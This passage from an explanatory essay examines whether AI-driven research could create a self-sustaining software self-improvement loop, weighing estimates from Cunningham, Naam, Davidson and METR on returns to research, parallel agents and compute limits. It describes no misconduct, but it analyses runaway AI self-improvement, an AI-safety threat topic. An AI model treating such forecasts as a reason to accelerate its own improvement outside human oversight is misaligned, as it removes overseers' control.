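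Whether the loop reaches the threshold depends on how much each point adds. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, doubling software quality would raise research effort by about 48%, when 100% is needed. On a log scale, the loop has 56% of the strength it needs.

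Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but that the return per point is rising. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, for example, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The average return over 16 points could therefore be below the threshold even if the return on the latest few points is above it.

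The result is also very sensitive to its inputs. The table shows the strength of the loop for three rates of software progress and three increases in research effort over the same 16 points, assuming in each case that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly software progress | Effort up 1.6 times | Effort up 4 times | Effort up 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
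| 3 times (Ho's 2024 study) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| 10 times (Ho's later best guess) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 2.12 |

The first column may be the most realistic. If labour has a weight of one third, making everyone four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The last column, which takes the 12-fold gain from the October polls at face value, is certainly too generous. Those answers concern a model that presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more points. But if software progress is tenfold and the increase in effort is a true fourfold, the loop is already self-sustaining.

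Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to what the formula gives for threefold progress and a 1.6-fold increase in effort. In a later essay, Naam points out that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This shows how little extra token use can achieve when experiments compete for the same chips. However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of research output, because a researcher with better advice may learn more from each experiment.

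Naam distinguishes five types of AI self-improvement, from making human researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first two, since AI already helps researchers and strong models can train smaller ones. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

These estimates cover only the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues have a larger version of their model that includes economic loops, such as revenue paying for more chips and data, but they leave these loops out of the calculation, partly because theloops work more slowly. The combined feedback is stronger than any single figure in the table, as long as investors and customers keep paying.

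### Thousands of agents at once

For AI researchers, λ depends on how well many copies of a model work together. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, so λ is 1. Naam objects that these are assumptions, and that experiments with groups of agents show much smaller gains.

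He distinguishes speed from the ability to solve harder problems. A thousand agents can finish a thousand unrelated jobs about a thousand times as fast as one agent, but the best evidence he found suggests that adding agents to a single hard problem brings gains that are logarithmic or worse. If the rate of improvement rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, N, the effective λ would be 1/ln N, or 0.14 for a thousand agents and 0.07 for a million. Both are below even the β of 0.2 for chips, so growth would slow.

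The most striking counterexample is OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would need about a century to work that many hours. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with a hundred agents, or with one agent and more time.

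Extra AI agents should help more if research divides into many separate jobs than if it is one hard problem. The NanoGPT speedrun consisted of dozens of small improvements that people could look for independently, which suggests that they would help there. But when METR had agents work on it, GPT-5.5 mostly produced new combinations of a few settings. Copies of one model may keep searching through the same ideas, whereas human researchers differ in training and taste. Naam thinks parallel agents can automate that kind of search but will do less for the conceptual breakthroughs that he thinks the self-improvement loop needs.

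His case against a λ of 1.4 is persuasive, and he finds no support for that value in the experiments with teams of agents. His case is weaker as evidence that λ is close to zero. He wishes there were more data, and developers have only recently begun to run large groups of agents. Agents that coordinate badly today could also improve with training, just as single agents got better at recovering from their own mistakes.

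### Does better software depend on growing compute?

Another objection is that estimates of the return to research may be too high because they come from a period of rapidly growing compute. Many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute as training runs get larger. That source of progress would disappear if AI did research on a fixed stock of chips.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. The size of the effect depends on how AI companies measure progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company concludes that its methods have become about 3.3 times as efficient.

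The company can remove the benefit of the larger scale by testing the new methods with the old amount of compute. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, the gain from better methods alone is 2.5 times. Davidson argues that companies probably make such comparisons every few months. Compute has less time to grow between them, so the bias is even smaller.

Even in Davidson's example, the correction lowers the estimated return to research by about a quarter, because growth rates depend on the logarithms of 3.3 and 2.5. A return of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, changing the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Comparing every four months would reduce the bias to roughly a third of that, so his conclusion holds unless the return is very close to 1.

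His reply works for measurements that companies make internally, but most of these are secret. The public estimate of threefold progress a year, which Cunningham and colleagues use, comes from models published over more than a decade of rapidly growing compute, and Gundlach and colleagues traced most of it to two scale-dependent improvements. The bias in that estimate could therefore be large, and the row for 1.5-fold progress shows how much weaker the loop would then be. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at equal compute, which would settle the matter.

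In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would then stop rising however good the algorithms became. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount. AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, but nobody knows how much they would gain.

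### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Even a loop that is strong enough today could stall, because AI helps with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55%, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further work on that process alone can't raise the overall gain above 2 times. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

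Some of the recent increase in effort also can't be repeated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so once the share is large, AI labour can grow only as fast as the company's compute and the efficiency of its models.

The acceleration may also be narrow. AI only has to get better at improving algorithms to keep the loop going. It could get better at that, and at other work that is easy to check, without getting much better at the rest of the work people do. METR's assessment can't rule this out, since its main estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Gains might spread later, for example if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far less data.

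Public records of discoveries provide evidence that doesn't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined these records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery, according to METR's *Notes*. Even if discovery had clearly sped up in these fields, progress could still be narrow, because people or programs can usually check results in all three. A simple count also gives minor and major findings the same weight, so it could rise sharply just because AI makes minor findings easier to produce.
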